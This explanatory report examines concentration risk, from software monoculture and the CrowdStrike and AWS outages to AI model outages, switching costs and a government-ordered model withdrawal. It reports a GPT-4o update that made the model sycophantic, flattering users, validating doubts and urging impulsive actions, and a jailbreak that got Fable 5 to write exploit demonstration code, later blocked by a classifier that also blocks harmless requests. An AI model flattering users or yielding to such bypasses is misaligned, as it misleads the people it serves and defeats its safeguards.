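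The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in its antitrust case, published the paper. The association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer soon lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a security firm with Microsoft as a major client, according to CRN's *Security Guru*. Geer blamed the paper, but eWeek reported that both companies denied Microsoft was involved.

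### The case for a single platform

In the debate *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. An airline standardises its fleet to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design fault grounds one of them. A company that writes its own software would also have to produce a version for each operating system it used.

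Bradner (2004) accepted that software monoculture was dangerous but thought it impossible to diversify enough to fix it. If an organisation split its computers among ten unrelated operating systems, a single flaw would threaten only about 10% of them, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems for personal computers.

By 2010 Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, had doubts too. In *Software Monoculture*, he noted that the Storm worm had affected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers that share an operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. Schneier expected one system secured by experts to be much safer than two set up by less expert staff. He added that two systems were "little better than one", because biological diversity comes from hundreds of varieties.

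Whether two systems are much better than one depends on how harm grows with the number of computers affected. If each system has flaws as often as a single one would, there will be twice as many failures, each half as large. If harm grows with the square of the number of computers affected, as in the earlier example of the hundred hospitals, two systems halve the average harm.

Schneier also argued that a mixed network is only as secure as its weakest part. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance each year of breaking into any one operating system, and a hospital splits its computers equally between two. The chance of at least one break-in rises from 10% to 19%, but the chance of losing both halves is only 1%. If either half gives access to all the patient records, a single system would protect them better, but the hospital would be more likely to stay open with two, provided an intruder in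 one half could not move to the other.

The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. A workshop of experts advised it to go ahead, according to *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). The experts believed, without data to confirm it, that most attacks exploited mistakes in how people had set up their computers. Experts can check one standard set-up much more carefully than thousands of different ones.

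The workshop also expected attackers to turn to flaws in the software itself, which all the computers would share. It therefore recommended automated diversity, such as having each computer arrange a program's memory at random, so that an attack designed for one computer will probably fail on another. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) calls this combination of uniform software and random variation "a very sensible defense". But a failed attack often crashes the program, so the method prevents intrusions better than it prevents outages.

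### How one file stopped 8.5 million computers

Part of CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can watch and block what other programs do. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon's code, which have to pass Microsoft's certification tests, and between releases it sends out small configuration files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch between the code and one of these files.

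1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The definition of this feature listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in the 21st field. Falcon never had to read the missing value. The first few files that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used the wildcard, and caused no trouble.
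3. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a file that told Falcon to look for something specific in the 21st field. An automatic checker had approved the file because it, too, expected 21 fields.
4. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so it tried to read an invalid part of memory, and Windows crashed.

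CrowdStrike sent out a corrected file after 78 minutes. But Falcon's kernel software loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious programs that also start early, so many computers crashed at every restart before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, a basic version of Windows, and delete the faulty file by hand. Many encrypted computers also needed their own recovery keys. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon to come back online.

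Repair by hand is one reason harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose a company's technicians can repair 600 computers a day. If 600 computers fail, each is out of use for half a day on average, and the company loses 300 computer-days. If ten times as many fail, the average wait is five days, and the company loses 30,000 computer-days, which is a hundred times as many.

### The scale of the damage

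The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but their failure grounded flights, stopped card payments and led hospitals to cancel operations, as Armangau (2024) reported in *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*. That figure is within the range Schneier gave for the Storm worm, which he used to show that computers were less uniform than critics feared. The number of computers affected is a poor guide to harm when airports and hospitals depend on some of them.

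Delta Air Lines cancelled almost 5,000 flights, according to a Reuters count cited in *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown*. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024), but it was seeking damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated interoperability cybersecurity the fateful tradeoff underlying the CrowdStrike incident* (2024) cites an estimate of $5 billion for the whole incident, so Delta suffered about a tenth of the damage if both figures are right.

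Aucsmith and Schneier had counted antivirus programs among the differences between Windows computers, but in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage a security program was the shared weakness. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2010 essay had described a smaller, earlier case, in which a faulty update to McAfee's antivirus software disabled his colleagues' Windows machines and they kept working on a few Linux and Mac computers.

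CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage even with the same number of customers. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, only about 85,000 would have failed. It now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them, but the last computers to get an update go longer without protection against a new attack.

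### Did regulation make the outage worse?

Some critics suspect that compliance rules and cyber-insurance questionnaires steered companies towards a few security vendors. Even if an insurer asks only whether every computer has software that detects intruders, a cautious manager may pick a vendor that any auditor will recognise. This claim is untested. A researcher could test it by comparing the security software of companies that face such questionnaires with that of similar companies that do not.

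A checklist could also add to the damage without favouring any vendor. If the checklist requires security software on every computer, a hospital cannot keep a few spare machines without it. Unless the hospital pays for a second product, one bad update can disable all its computers.

A Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally close off Windows as Apple closes off its own system, because of a 2009 agreement with the European Commission. In the published undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised that competitors could use the same Windows programming interfaces as its own security products. This promise of equal treatment does not by itself require Microsoft to let other companies into the kernel. Microsoft could have moved its own security products out of the kernel and offered competitors the same access from outside.

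Closing the Windows kernel to outside security vendors would have been difficult in practice. CrowdStrike wrote after the outage that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. Competitors had also resisted earlier attempts to keep them out. Before the release of Windows Vista, a security company quoted by Stratechery complained that Microsoft was closing the kernel to outside vendors and could make computers less secure. The undertaking probably made closing the kernel harder, because Microsoft would have had to move its own products out too.

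The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats and had never raised such a concern, before or after the outage. Crofts and Hirst (2024) report that the EU's top competition enforcer later denied that EU competition law had made the outage worse.

The comparison with Apple is weak evidence for Microsoft's claim. CrowdStrike sent the faulty file only to Windows computers, so Macs would have been unaffected no matter how open their kernel was. Linux computers were also unaffected, even though Linux lets outside software into its kernel.

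A closed kernel would also have created a different monoculture. If only Microsoft's security software could run in the kernel, CrowdStrike could not have crashed Windows in this way, but a similar mistake by Microsoft could have affected far more than 1% of Windows computers. Equal access for competitors may make an accident more likely, since more companies can cause one, but it limits how many computers any one company's mistake can affect.

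### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*. The fault was in the automatic management of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to convert names into numerical addresses.

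AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program regularly wrote new lists of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Three copies of a second program, running in separate locations, published the lists to a directory. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its list was newer than the published one, but before it published the list, another copy published a more recent one. The slow copy then overwrote that list with its old one. The other copy was deleting old lists at the time, so it deleted this one too, which left the directory with no address for DynamoDB in that region.

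AWS ran three copies so that the service would survive if one failed. The fault arose from a clash between two of the copies, and running three did not protect against a flaw in the design they shared. Geer and colleagues had warned in 2003 that backups do not help against a flaw that every backup has.

Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the directory less than two hours later. But the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours because other systems had trouble restarting. One had to renew its connections to so many servers at once that the renewals expired before it could finish.

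Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But some services in other regions also depended on the failed one, and their customers may not have known. For a time, customers in every AWS region could not use one common type of login to query Redshift, another Amazon database. A company that pays for computers in two regions may therefore still depend on one of them.

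### Outages and errors of judgement

During the same outage, AWS's customer support site showed why an invalid response can be harder to handle than no response. AWS had designed the site to bypass a system that held account information if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

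Many defences against shared failure work only if the failure is detected. A backup takes over when the main system stops, and a company halts a staged update when the first computers crash. An AI model that gives a plausible but wrong answer will trigger neither response unless someone checks whether its answers are correct.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI model, and each has it read 50 scans a day. If the model stops for a day, 5,000 scans are delayed, but every hospital knows which ones, and its doctors can read the urgent ones themselves. Suppose instead that an update makes the model miss a type of tumour that appears in one scan in 1,000. The computers keep working, but together the hospitals miss five tumours a day, or about 900 in six months. Each hospital misses about nine in that time, few enough that its doctors could attribute them to chance.

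Monoculture also makes such an error harder to discover. If half the hospitals used a model without the flaw, their higher rate of cancer diagnoses would hint at the problem. If all of them use the flawed model, the rate falls everywhere and there is no unaffected group for comparison. A second model helps only if it detects the tumours the first one misses, and tests of today's models show that competing models' errors often overlap.

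An outage can also do lasting harm, for instance if it forces a hospital to cancel an urgent operation. Once someone discovers a shared error of judgement, the developer can correct the model for every hospital at once. The hospitals can then rerun it on the scans they have kept, although some of the tumours will have had six months to grow.

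## What has happened when widely used AI models failed, changed or were withdrawn?

Since 2025, popular AI models have stopped working for hours, changed behavior within a day and been withdrawn because of a government order. Each event affected many of one company's users at about the same time, but competing models usually remained available. More providers would have made most of these events less harmful, but would help less against an order that covered several companies or a flaw that their models shared.

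### Services that stopped

Late on June 9, 2025, an automatic update disconnected many of the servers that run OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the update restarted a network management program, which conflicted with another networking tool. The servers lost the routes they used to reach other machines. OpenAI had no emergency tool for reconnecting them quickly, so engineers had to reinstall the software on many of them. Full recovery took more than 15 hours.

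Error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California (10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London), covering most of the European working day. OpenAI has since turned off automatic daily updates on the affected servers.

Because most API requests still succeeded, software could often get an answer by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of failing, only 1.6% of requests would fail three times in a row. But if every customer made up to three attempts, traffic would rise by about 31% when the servers were already short of capacity, which could prolong the outage.

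Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had elevated error rates on March 27, 2026. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of Anthropic's status log, lists the incident as lasting 9 hours and 46 minutes, although error rates returned to normal in less than seven hours. Anthropic blamed a network problem that disrupted communication between parts of its system, and fixed it by moving the work to healthy machines.

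A second Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had errors for part of that time, so it would have been an unreliable backup for Opus. The log lists Claude for Government among the affected products, along with the public chatbot and the API. A federal agency and a start-up using different Anthropic products could therefore lose service at the same time.

Shorter failures are common. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* cites a monitoring service that counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November 2026, many of which may have been minor. One on November 11 affected logins and several other features for about 10 hours. Two weeks later, paying subscribers, including businesses, had trouble with conversations, according to UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026).

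Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incident report gives the number of users who switched to a competitor. Switching would have helped only if the competitor was working, and UNN also reported that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok had major outages at the same time on September 3, 2026. If each service had a major outage on 5% of days, independently of the others, all three would fail on the same day only about once in 22 years.

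When several AI services fail at once, there is good reason to look for a common cause. The services might share a cloud or network, or users of one failed chatbot might overload the others. More providers on separate infrastructure would protect against the first problem, and spare capacity would help with the second. Sites such as Downdetector collect users' reports without confirming the cause or scale of a fault, so complaints alone can't show which explanation is right.

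### A model that began to flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a four-day change could affect a very large number of conversations.

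OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small group of users gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model.

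With more providers, this update would have reached fewer people. Its users could also have moved to another chatbot, although other developers also train on people's ratings and may produce the same fault. Companies that use models through an API have more direct protection because they can often choose a dated version that stays the same when the chatbot changes. A hospital, for example, could test an update on its own cases before adopting it, as long as the developer still offered the old version.

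### A model withdrawn by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from accessing them, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026).

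According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models remained available. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, as some proposals would require cloud companies to do, it might have kept serving Americans, though foreign users would still have lost access.

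The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of its national security concern.

Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no special danger. When the company repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it by running the same requests.

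The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had no fixed date for its return. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on June 26, while Anthropic was still discussing access for other partners, including foreign ones. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

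Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the method in the Amazon report. It blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Any Fable 5 user who asks for help with a harmless bug could therefore get an answer from a weaker model.

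Anthropic gave no figures for how many customers switched to competitors during the suspension. Few customers could have come to depend on a model that was three days old. Fable 5 also scored less than one point above GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index, so most users had a close substitute. The suspension probably hurt Anthropic more than its customers, because competitors soon overtake a leading model.

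A second supplier helps only if the order doesn't also cover it. If the government had treated the ability to write that demonstration as grounds for suspension, the same reasoning would have applied to GPT-5.5. A British company that used Claude and kept GPT-5.5 as a backup could then have lost both on the same evening.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such bypasses, known as jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale might make governments act more predictably, but it could also lead to several suspensions at once if one new jailbreak worked on several companies' models.

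### The threat to withdraw models from Cursor

Cursor is an AI programming tool that offers models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On August 28 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the final day.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. OpenAI claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice of cancellation the contract provided for, but would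 not supply any new models in the meantime.

The companies also compete with each other. xAI develops its own models, and OpenAI sells a programming tool called Codex. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a comment from the market research firm IDC, interpreted the decision as a way to use model access to compete. OpenAI may have both distrusted Musk's companies and wanted an advantage for Codex.

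Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access on November 12 instead of cutting it off, set no new deadline, and announced a new agreement on December 2. Under the agreement, Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, with stronger protections on how people use the models and their outputs.

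Cursor's users therefore kept the OpenAI models they already had, but for about three months the tool had no contractual right to new ones. Even after a complete withdrawal, IDC notes, programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. Cursor also offered other developers' models. Neither OpenAI nor SpaceX published figures showing whether customers left during the dispute.

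OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic repeats unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue from a popular tool before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to make OpenAI a major customer of its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If the second guess is right, SpaceX's control of compute helped determine which models Cursor's users could use.

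### Which events would more providers have softened?

| Event | Duration | Notice | Would more providers have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI outage, June 2025 | More than 15 hours | None | Yes, if they used separate infrastructure |
| Anthropic outage, March 2026 | Less than 10 hours | None | Yes, on the same condition |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About four days | None | Partly, because competitors may also train models to flatter |
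| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | About 18 days | None | Yes, because the order covered only one company |
| Cursor dispute, autumn 2026 | No cut-off, but about three months without a right to new models | 76 days | Yes, and Cursor already offered other developers' models |

Adding providers to the market does not by itself make outages rarer for a customer that uses only one. If every provider has an outage on 1% of days, a hospital with one provider loses its AI on 1% of days whether the market has three providers or thirty. More providers do reduce the number of hospitals that lose their AI at the same time. With three equal providers, an outage affects a third of hospitals. With thirty, it affects about 3%, although there are ten times as many outages across the market.

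Alternative models are much more useful when customers have notice of a withdrawal. In 76 days, a company can test another model on its own work and rewrite its instructions. Users of Fable 5 did not have that time, and the order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. A company that starts looking for a second provider only after the first one fails may benefit little from having many to choose from.

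In the same year, the Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, excluded the company. It began by announcing a six-month phase-out, which left time to find replacements. More developers would have given the department more choice, but they might also have refused the terms that Anthropic refused.

### What authorities are preparing for

In 2026 the UK Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government's work, asked for an estimate of what the country would lose if British users could no longer use frontier models. The Fable 5 order makes such a loss of access more credible because it deliberately applied to foreign nationals. British users would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to keep its American customers. But the order covered two models from one company, while the Cabinet Office asked about frontier models in general.

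The size of the loss depends mainly on substitutes. Suppose 5 million British workers each save half an hour a week with these models, worth £10 per worker. Together they gain £50 million a week, so a year without any replacement would cost £2.6 billion. If open-weight models restored four fifths of the benefit after four weeks, the year's loss would fall to

4 × £50 million + 48 × £10 million = £680 million.

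This calculation leaves out the cost of moving, and any harm done in the first days if hospitals or banks had no backup. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the second figure may be more accurate, provided Britain had enough chips to run them. Adding another American provider would help little, because the same government could restrict it too.

Financial authorities worry more about errors that firms share. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole financial system. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), it warned that if many banks relied on models with the same weakness, they could all underestimate the same risk and lend too much as a result. The committee compared this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. It also considered the risks of trading models that buy and sell together, and of a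 failure at an AI supplier that many firms could not quickly replace.

A shared lending error could be worse than a series of separate ones. Suppose ten banks each have £20 billion of loans and can absorb losses of £600 million. A faulty model then causes losses of 4%, or £800 million, at each bank that uses it. If only one bank uses the model, the other nine could buy some of its loans or take it over. If all ten use it, they lose £8 billion in total, each is £200 million short, and none can rescue another.

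Preparation is at an early stage. The Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities from the largest economies, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that most authorities had only begun to monitor AI use and lacked good data on it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI. In such a test, regulators might ask every bank to assume that its main model had underestimated defaults for a year, and then add up the losses.

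There appears to be no documented case of many institutions making seriously harmful decisions at the same time because they relied on the same AI model. The GPT-4o update came closest, because it made ChatGPT give its users worse advice at the same time. But it mainly affected individual conversations, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring. Users could see the flattery and complained about it publicly, but a bank customer who is wrongly refused a loan sees only one decision and can't tell whether other banks used the same model. Someone would have to compare decisions across banks to find a pattern, and few regulators collect the data needed.

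## Can users switch models easily enough to offset dependence?

Two companies that published the results of moving to a new AI model lost little accuracy or gained some, but both had to retest their products first. Few companies appear to keep a second model ready to take over immediately. A tested backup is worth having in case of outages, withdrawals and price rises, but it protects much less against errors that competing models share.

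### Connections and instructions

Connecting software to a different model is one of the smallest obstacles to switching. OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through a single interface, charges customers a 5.5% fee when they buy credit (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). A company that spends $100,000 a year on models can avoid most of the work of connecting to new ones for about $5,500 a year.

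Prompts are harder to move between models. These are the written instructions in a business application that tell a model what to do, often with examples and a required format. Engineers adjust them until one model behaves as they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words.

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, when it is given a prompt tuned for another model instead of one tuned for itself.

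| Prompt tuned for | Model that used it | Accuracy | Accuracy with its own tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 79.47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% |

These losses are measured against the best prompt an automated search found for the new model, not against a company's accuracy before it switched. A company could switch from GPT-4o to o3, get more correct answers than before, and still score six points lower than o3 would with that best prompt.

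Comparisons with a model's ordinary performance find smaller effects. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for 11 models and tried each prompt on the other ten. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% on a test of whether one statement follows from another. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models improved results on chess puzzles, 16 worsened them and two made no difference. A company can't tell how its own prompts will transfer without testing them.

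Tursio sells software that turns questions into database searches. On GPT-4-32k, the software always passed all of the company's tests. With the same prompts, it passed 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* that the newer models sometimes invented column names or misread what a column meant. More explicit instructions raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%.

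Even a 2% failure rate can matter, because each Tursio search makes 33 calls to AI models on average. If every call had an independent 1% chance of a new fault, about 28% of searches (1 − 0.99^33) would contain at least one.

Tursio stayed with OpenAI, but Verint, which makes customer-service software, changed developers. It had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that the old prompt worked "surprisingly well" on other models. They rewrote it for one candidate model, by hand and with two automated tools, but no version was clearly better than the original.

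When prompts were moved between models, formatting caused more trouble than meaning. Verint's product needs answers in XML, a strict layout that other software can read, and two of OpenAI's open-weight models could not produce it consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem until engineers added examples to the prompt. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that, on 128,000 labelled cases, instructions about meaning transferred reliably while formatting rules needed rework. Automated translation matched prompts written by experts and cut manual revision by 97%.

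Companies also give instructions to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), the rate at which agents followed their rules under pressure differed by up to 3.3 percentage points between models. That difference is small for an agent that sorts email but could be serious for one that makes payments.

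A backup model that takes over mid-conversation also has to continue from what the first model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that switching models changed scores by up to about 0.04 in either direction, and by almost nothing within the GPT-5 family. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that weaker models generally did better after taking over a stronger model's conversation, and that they seemed to adopt some of its behaviour.

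### Fine-tuned models and stored data

When a company fine-tunes a closed model, the adjusted weights normally stay on the provider's servers, because handing them over would reveal the model itself. The company can reuse its training examples elsewhere, but it must pay for the training and testing again.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can move the result to any host with suitable chips. But if it switches to a different model, it has to fine-tune again, because the adjustments fit only the original weights. *Don't Start Over* describes this problem for services that train a small set of numbers to personalise a model for each user. When the model changes, those numbers stop working, and the service has to retrain them for every user.

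Moving stored data is often cheap by comparison. If a cloud company charges 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its data centres, a hospital would pay $4,500 to move 50,000 gigabytes of records. Sending text to a model in another cloud costs far less. A Tursio search sends models about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 24 kilobytes of text, so a million searches would cost about $2 in transfer fees at that rate.

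Small users may pay nothing to move their data. TechRound reports that Amazon's cloud, AWS, lets customers transfer 100 gigabytes a month for free, and that this covers most of them. Fees matter mainly to companies that continually send large files, such as medical scans or video, between clouds.

### Testing, approval and contracts

Testing is probably the largest cost of switching models for many companies, because they must repeat it for each product. Verint first excluded models that failed its internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in its customers' regions, which left eleven. It then rejected those that produced the wrong format, answered less accurately, responded too slowly or declined too many questions.

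Verint used an AI model to grade the answers, but first had to find out how often the grader was wrong. Three people judged 146 answers together. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader accepted 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. If it accepts a share r of a model's answers, the true share of correct answers is roughly

(r − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375).

A model with an 80% acceptance rate is therefore correct about 80% of the time, while one with an 85% rate is correct about 90%. A company that compared only the grader's marks would see about half of the real difference.

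After this correction, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered about 13 percentage points more of Verint's own questions correctly than the old model did, and Qwen3-32B about 10 points more. Amazon's Nova Micro did 9 points worse. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work because Claude 4.5 Haiku was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions Verint compared. Qwen3-32B could not process files, so Verint added Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for that. Verint was replacing an old model with newer ones, so it was more likely to gain accuracy than a company that suddenly lost today's best model.

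Verint has to make such moves about every 12 months as developers retire models. Tursio had a year's notice before the shutdown of GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview. So even a company that stays with one developer has to retest. If it tests competitors' models at the same time, the extra cost of changing developers may be fairly small.

Some customers also need outside approval, such as the security authorisation that American federal agencies require for cloud services. A technically easy change can still take these customers months.

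Contracts can make switching expensive even when it is technically easy. Cloud companies often give discounts to customers who promise to spend a certain amount. Suppose a bank has $4 million left to spend under such a contract, and a competitor offers to do the remaining work for $3 million. If the bank still owes the $4 million after leaving, switching will raise its total bill by $3 million instead of cutting it by $1 million.

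Such a promise may tie the bank to a cloud but not to a model. Microsoft, for example, now sells Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's through its cloud. If purchases of either count towards the promised amount, the bank can change models without penalty, but both will run on the same company's cloud.

### Tools that make switching easier

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI systems to databases and other software. Without a shared standard, a company with four models and twenty tools might need 80 connectors, one for each pair. A shared standard reduces that to about 24, one for each model and one for each tool. The protocol does not ensure that a new model will use the tools as well as the old one did.

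In the Fortune opinion column *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, Messer (2026) warns that proprietary extras can undo the benefit of a standard. He compares AI companies with Oracle, whose databases use the standard language SQL but also offer Oracle's own language. Customers who wrote decades of business rules in Oracle's language could leave only by rewriting them. A company that builds agents with one developer's proprietary tools could face similar rewriting if it switched.

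Routing services such as OpenRouter can choose a model or host for each request and try another if the first fails. But customers then share a dependence on the router, and a fault in it could cut them off from every model at once. Routers may also send many customers to the same host. In the sample for *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), 77.1% of default routing settings favoured performance. If these settings all direct requests to the fastest host, a sudden rise in demand could overload it.

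Customers who use open-weight models have the most hosts to choose from. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies running models for OpenRouter's customers by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. Fourteen open models each had at least ten hosts, while most closed models had only one. Open models also cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores.

A model with the same published weights can work differently on another host. A host may limit how much text the model can read, or store its weights less precisely to save memory. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models on competing hosts. One host's version of a model was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Hosts that charged more were faster, but not reliably better or more available. A hospital that moves its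 model to a new host therefore still has to test it there.

### How many companies use several models?

The chart with Messer's column shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rising from 68% to 81%. These figures match a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes the respondents as 100 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, and the company that ran the survey did not choose the executives at random.

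The 81% includes companies that were only testing a model. A bank that uses OpenAI's models for all its work and is testing two others would count. The 13-point increase is also uncertain. If the earlier survey also had about 100 respondents, the margin of error on the increase would be about 12 points even with random sampling.

Actual usage suggests much heavier dependence on one model. Demirer and colleagues studied companies that bought models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most companies that used several still gave more than 90% of their work to one. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so many of these companies were using several models from the same developer.

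The survey and the Azure data are compatible because they cover different companies, and a large company may buy models through several clouds. But a company that uses a second model for 2% of its work has not shown that this model could do the rest.

On OpenRouter, customers adopt new models quickly. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model jumps on release and settles within a few weeks. Popular programming and chat applications also used several models at once. A later study by Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed that February.

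Much of this movement stayed within one developer's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while rival models lost little use. Customers may have preferred Anthropic's models for programming, or found it easier to keep prompts that already worked well with those models.

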